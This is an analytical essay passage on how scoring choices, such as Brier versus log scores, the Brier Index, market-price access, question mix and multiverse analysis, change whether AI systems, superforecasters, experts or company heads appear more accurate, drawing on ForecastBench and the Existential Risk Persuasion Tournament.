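But it assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard whenever the forecasts were made. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, matching the superforecasters' margin takes more skill now than it did then, and it takes less if prices have become less accurate.

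A forecaster's margin over the market can also depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that, across questions, the average forecaster's error rose by only about 0.67 for each increase of 1 in the market's error. Someone who answers many hard questions will therefore look better against the market than someone who answers easy ones. For the superforecasters, switching to the pool's mix of questions would barely change the margin, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

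### The dispute over parity

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of humanlike judgment.

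The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation linking them to newer models grows less reliable with time. It added that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts were a snapshot from July 2024, made by people who rarely updated and mostly lacked the benefits of teamwork, whereas the AI systems kept improving. In April, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had said that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight of them answered each one. A basic commercial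 project uses at least 16. AI developers can now tune their systems to dataset questions whose form and sources are public.

These are good reasons to think that ForecastBench understates what a well-run team of superforecasters could do today, but they are weaker as objections to the scoring. Age alone doesn't put a forecast at a disadvantage, because each side predicted events that were still in the future when it made its forecasts. The adjustment is meant to account for the different questions.

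A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the forum version of the October 2025 post, objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model, since combining forecasts usually improves them. This was a strong objection to the GPT-4.5 comparison, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

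The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, which is a stronger claim than the institute made.

The best evidence so far that AI forecasters are close to parity with professionals comes from Metaculus contests, where both answer the same questions and scores need no adjustment for difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals won every quarterly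 contest "by a large margin", which was true of some earlier contests but not of those in spring and summer 2026. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

### Showing forecasters a market price

Good Judgment also objected that AI systems may copy the market. ForecastBench's main leaderboard allows models to see the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

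The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so this advantage wasn't unique to AI. But a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can do fairly well on the market questions by repeating the price, so only improvement on the price is evidence of judgment.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would earn by copying the price. The first two rows below come from the institute's test models, which answered the same questions with and without the price.

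| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Test models without the price | 51.5 |
| Test models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Test models that weren't shown the price did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price shown. Those 204 weren't necessarily copying, since a system can reach a similar number independently or look up a newer price.

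Dominus's most striking result needs more caution because its tests are stricter than the post suggests. The post reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. But the adjusted score these tests use is based on the market's price on the due date, which was about ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entry that exactly copied the older price would also have lost to the newer one.

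Without the correction for multiple tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction because other people had singled out both beforehand. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

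*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* supports the general finding on a smaller sample. On 200 market questions, the market price alone scored 81.5, Cassi's system 82.0 and BLF 83.8. Neither lead over the price was large enough to rule out chance.

Comparing company heads with academics is also unfair if only one group saw a market price or crowd forecast before answering, even if both groups answered on the same date. The scorer should record who saw which price or crowd forecast, and compare each forecaster with it as well as with the other group.

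### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index as its main published measure. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explained that squared probabilities mean little to most readers. The change moved the date when AI was projected to match superforecasters from March 2027 to May 2027, without any new forecasts or outcomes.

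The date moved because the institute had drawn a straight line through the best models' scores, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Lowering the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10 adds 3.0 points to the index, but lowering it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. If the Brier score improves steadily, the index therefore rises faster over time, and a straight line fitted to it gives a later date for matching the superforecasters. The institute had no strong evidence for either line. The two-month difference is also small compared with the confidence intervals, which ran from February 2026 to January 2028 for the Brier score and from April 2026 to May 2028 for the index. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, which falls inside both intervals.

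The published index can also change for people who have stopped forecasting. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although no forecast changed. Dominus traced the fall to C:

| | April 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' margin over the market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
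| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As more questions resolved, the market's average error rose, and C rose with it. C is the same for every entry on a given day, so it can't explain why Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters in late June. But it does affect how large a lead looks as a percentage. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's C, the same forecasts would have made that figure 33%. The margin over the market is a better figure to quote because C doesn't affect it.

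Readers told the institute about another flaw in the index. On a single question, it amounts to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index was strictly proper, but showed that with ten independent questions, the best strategy is already close to reporting the probabilities one believes. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

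They also point out that switching to the index leaves the ranking unchanged, but this holds only if the scorer averages all the Brier scores before converting them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* converts market and dataset scores separately and then averages the two indexes. Cassi's system then leads Grok by 70.8 to 70.5, although Grok has the better average Brier score, 0.096 to 0.098.

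## How the choices change which group looks more accurate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Over all 38, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. But on four AI outcomes, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both results are correct, so which group looks more accurate depends on which questions are counted.

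### The tournament's results

The XPT was a fairer comparison than most, because both groups' forecasts have the same issue date. Participants spent four months refining their forecasts and arguments in teams and stopped updating on October 31, 2022 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found overall parity between the two groups. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and that the differences were not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard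 deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

The four AI outcomes were language models' scores on three benchmarks, and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
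| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from which questions each result covers. The four AI outcomes make up about a tenth of the 38 questions, and in all four AI improved faster than either group expected. Whichever group expected more progress was bound to do better on them. On climate technology, progress was slower than expected:

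| 2024 outcome | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

The superforecasters were closer on both. They expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. The overall tie may therefore depend as much on the mix of fast-moving and slow-moving subjects as on the skill of the two groups. The experts would probably have come out ahead in a tournament with twenty questions on AI benchmarks and none on hydrogen.

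The mix of questions also explains why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about slow-moving quantities that kept following their trends. If none of ten unlikely events happens, someone who gave each a 5% chance does slightly worse than a formula that gave each no chance. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast of the benchmark scores, but questions about those scores were a small part of the total.

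Weighting can also change which group looks more accurate. Dominus notes that ForecastBench gives the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions the same total weight as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. Weighting the XPT's four topics (AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks) equally would be just as defensible as weighting its 38 questions equally, and might put a different group ahead.

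When the outcome is a number, the AI percentages also depend on how the scorer defines "what happened". *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how tournaments commonly divide the possible values into ranges and ask for the probability of each. Suppose an expert expects a benchmark score of about 70 and a superforecaster expects about 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual score is 72.

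| Range that contains the outcome | Expert's probability | Superforecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 68% | 48% |
| 50 to 75 | 67% | 77% |

The expert's best guess was much closer, but the superforecaster gets the better score if the range happens to run from 50 to 75. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this problem because it uses every possible threshold.

Each percentage for the AI outcomes summarizes a whole group's forecasts, while the overall comparison is about the accuracy of individual members. In the XPT, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual performance by roughly one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the groups. Comparing the experts' median with individual superforecasters would therefore almost certainly make the experts look better, and comparing the superforecasters' median with individual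 experts would do the reverse. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating a forecast of "no change", but not of beating the trend.

A group's figure can also come from very few people. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If the benchmark questions had nine expert answers, one person who said 90% instead of 10% would have raised the average by about nine percentage points.

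Finally, the overall gap is measured in standard deviations, and standardizing can reverse a comparison. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* divided each question's scores by their standard deviation, which gives a question on which everyone nearly agreed as much influence as one on which they disagreed widely. Suppose one AI question has a surprising outcome, while on nine others the experts say 10%, the superforecasters say 6% and the event doesn't happen.

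| | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score | Standard deviation of all scores | Standardized lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI question | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.30 | Experts by 0.80 |
| Each quiet question | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Superforecasters by 0.32 |
| Average of all ten | 0.067 | 0.085 | | Superforecasters by 0.21 |

The experts have the better Brier score, but the superforecasters have the better standardized score. The Brier score is more useful to someone who cares about large errors. The standardized score is better at detecting a small but consistent advantage, although some of that advantage may just come from a habit of saying "no".

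Assessments of company leaders conflict just as much. Todd found that over 18 months, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. On AI Forecast Ledger, three of the four misses are forecasts by Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. The ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions and judges each one by its deadline, whereas Todd gives considerable credit to forecasts of events that happen a year late.

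### Brier and log rankings

The four AI outcomes also show how much the scoring rule can change the size of a gap. (The gaps below come from unrounded scores.)

| | Brier: experts | Brier: superforecasters | Gap | Log: experts | Log: superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | −1.54 | −2.38 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.30 | −1.39 | −2.63 | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.83 | −1.60 | 0.77 |
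| Olympiad gold | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.12 | −2.45 | −3.77 | 1.32 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.24 | −1.55 | −2.60 | 1.04 |

The gap between the groups' Brier scores is smallest on the Olympiad and largest on QuALITY, while the gap between their log scores is largest on the Olympiad and smallest on QuALITY. This is because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities and the log score depends on relative ones, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains. The groups' probabilities for the Olympiad were only 6 percentage points apart, but the experts' was 3.7 times as high. For QuALITY they were 23 points apart, but the higher was only 2.2 times the lower.

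Taking square roots, as Kučinskas and colleagues suggest, makes the average Brier scores easier to interpret. The experts scored as if they had given every outcome a 24% chance, and the superforecasters as if they had given every outcome a 9% chance. Both groups scored far worse than someone who always said 50%, but almost anyone would score badly on a list of surprises.

The superforecasters can't score better than the experts on these four outcomes under any proper scoring rule, because all four happened and the experts gave each a higher probability. On other questions, which group scores better can depend on the rule. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1%, and the median of five AI experts was 9%. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 25 unrelated events, another gives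 9% to each, and one of the events happens.

| Forecast for every event | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | −0.194 |
| 9% | 0.041 | −0.187 |

The 1% forecaster has a better Brier score than the 9% forecaster but a worse log score. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the risk at which the reader would act. Someone should take precautions whenever the risk is above 2% if a false alarm means a loss of 2 units and an unprepared-for event means a loss of 98. For that person, relying on the 9% forecasts leads to 24 false alarms, a total loss of 48, while relying on the 1% forecasts leads to one missed event, a loss of 98. For someone with a threshold of 6%, the losses are 144 with the 9% forecasts and 94 with the 1% forecasts, so the 1% forecasts are better. The advantage switches from the 9% forecasts to the 1% forecasts at a threshold of 4%.

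Every proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted average over such thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, and the log score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore treats the choice of rule as a value judgment about which differences in probability matter. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another.

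Scorers can avoid choosing a single scoring rule by plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold, which is called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. But the curves often cross. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), which of two solar flare forecasts is better depends on the rule, and in an example in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), most pairs of forecasters have no overall winner.

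With three or more possible outcomes, the rules can rank two forecasts differently even on a single event. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second person gets the better log score because they gave the actual result a higher probability. The first gets the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.20, on MacKay's scale) because they spread the remaining probability more evenly. This can also happen whenever a scorer divides a benchmark's possible results into three or more ranges.

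### Quotes against a survey

Conversion rules can change which group looks more accurate even when the forecasts and outcomes stay the same. Suppose, for example, that company heads say in interviews that AI "will" reach each of four milestones within 5.5 years. In a survey on the same day, researchers' median answers give each milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. AI reaches two of the four within 5.5 years.

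If the scorer reads "will" as 70%, the quotes have a Brier score of 0.29, and if the scorer reads it as 90%, they have a score of 0.41. The survey answers don't include a probability for year 5.5, so the scorer has to estimate one. Rounding down gives 10% and a Brier score of 0.41, a log-normal curve gives 26% and a score of 0.31, and a constant hazard gives 32% and a score of 0.28.

| | Survey rounded down (0.41) | Log-normal (0.31) | Constant hazard (0.28) |
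|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" means 70% (0.29) | Company heads lead by 0.12 | Company heads lead by 0.02 | Researchers lead by 0.01 |
| "Will" means 90% (0.41) | Tie | Researchers lead by 0.10 | Researchers lead by 0.13 |

The researchers lead in three of the six combinations, the company heads lead in two, and one is a tie. A scorer could favor either group by a comfortable margin without using an obviously unreasonable rule. The log score gives the same result in each combination, so switching to it wouldn't prevent this.

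Every score in the table is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by always saying 50%. Each group gave the same probability to all four milestones, so neither showed any ability to predict which ones AI would reach. Because half of the milestones were reached, the group whose probability is closer to 50% gets the better score. The tie occurs because 90% and 10% are equally far from 50%.

Small changes in the outcomes affect which group looks more accurate even more than the conversion rules do, so a single disputed resolution could decide the result. The company heads would have led in all six combinations if AI had reached three milestones, and the researchers would have led in all six if it had reached only one.

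### Testing every combination

In a multiverse analysis, social scientists repeat an analysis with every reasonable set of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove implausible or invalid combinations, and run the rest. The paper applies these steps to a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. Six decisions gave 144 combinations, and the estimated effect was positive in all of them, although some of the uncertainty ranges included zero. A comparison of forecasters would be fairly convincing if its result were this consistent.

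For AI forecasts, the scorer should write down the decisions and the options for each before looking at any outcomes. Three readings of "will", three rules for survey dates, two ways of combining respondents, two treatments of partial hits and two scoring rules give 72 combinations. If testing all of them is impractical, Linde and colleagues recommend testing a small set of important ones. They want the choice of that set registered in advance too, because it gives the researcher another opportunity to influence the result.

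The scorer should also report combinations of choices that don't give a meaningful result, such as a log score made unusable by a single 0% forecast. Replacing the 0% with 1% is another choice the scorer should report.

A good way to present the results is a chart that orders all the combinations by the size of the lead and marks the options used in each. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) does this for ten published studies, marking the three decisions in each that most often overturned the original finding. In the constructed example, the chart would show that the researchers never trail when "will" means 90%, but lead only with a constant hazard when it means 70%.

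The share of combinations in which each group leads is a useful summary, but it isn't the probability that the group is better. Adding a reading of 99%, which gives the quotes a score of 0.49, would add three combinations, all won by the researchers. Their share would rise from 50% to 67% without any new evidence about either group. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a related dispute in which some researchers draw a joint conclusion from the whole set of results, while others use it mainly to identify the choices that matter. The second use is safer for comparing forecasters, because the number of combinations depends on how many options the scorer thought of.

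### Luck and related milestones

Even a group that leads in every combination may have been lucky. Suppose every event on a list has a 40% chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 40% while another says 50%. The better forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.11 whenever an event happens and better by 0.09 whenever it doesn't, an average advantage of only 0.01. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 380 independent questions. With 38 resolved questions, the XPT could easily fail to detect a modest difference in skill. MacKay, who won the first football prediction tournament at York's mathematics department with rough estimates, writes that skill outweighs luck only in the long run.

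Resampling the questions gives a rough measure of this uncertainty. The scorer draws a new list of the same length at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates both groups' scores. Doing this thousands of times shows how often the same group leads. Each draw has to keep both groups' forecasts for a question together, so that both groups are scored against the same outcomes. The four questions in the constructed example are far too few to show which group is more accurate, because the group that leads under any given combination keeps its lead in only 69% of the draws.

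Resampling single questions assumes that they are independent, which AI milestones often aren't. A model that is unexpectedly good at reasoning may raise scores on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad together. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ between the groups' score differences, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four milestones are worth only 1.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 38 questions to about eight.

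The XPT's AI outcomes show how much this could matter. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all of them would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes would then favor the experts' forecasts by 65 to 1. But suppose a single breakthrough would produce all four, so that the other three were certain to happen if AI won Olympiad gold. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is presumably somewhere in between, but a scorer who adds up the four log scores as separate evidence is assuming it is 65 to 1.

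To allow for this, the scorer can put related milestones into groups and resample whole groups rather than single questions. With only two or three groups, resampling isn't very informative, so it is better to leave out one group at a time and see whether the leader changes. The scorer should define the groups in advance, because it is too easy to decide afterwards that two inconvenient results were the same milestone.

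### Unequal combinations

One objection to counting combinations is that some are more reasonable than others. A log-normal curve represents the survey respondents' likely beliefs better than rounding down or a constant hazard does, so giving all three rules equal weight could make a fairly clear result look uncertain.

The objection is correct and is a reason to remove bad combinations before running the analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that the set needn't include every possible combination, because some may be invalid, unjustified or redundant. Linear interpolation and a log-normal curve give 24% and 26% in the constructed example, so including both would effectively count one approach twice. All the combinations must also answer the same question, so a comparison of whose forecast was closer on a given day shouldn't be in the same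 set as one of who made better use of the information they had.

Removing combinations can change a conclusion. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only models that matched a causal explanation someone was willing to defend. This reversed one verdict that a finding was fragile but did not change another. A similar test for forecasts is whether someone would defend a rule without knowing which group it helps. Scorers can also weight the remaining rules, as long as they fix the weights in advance and publish the unweighted results too.

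In the constructed example, this test probably leaves only the log-normal curve for the survey. That narrows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because the leader still depends on what probability "will" stands for. The company heads lead if it stands for less than 74%, and the researchers lead if it stands for more. At 90%, a reasonable default for an unhedged statement, the researchers did better on these four milestones. Asking the company heads for a percentage would have done more to settle the comparison than trying another hundred combinations.
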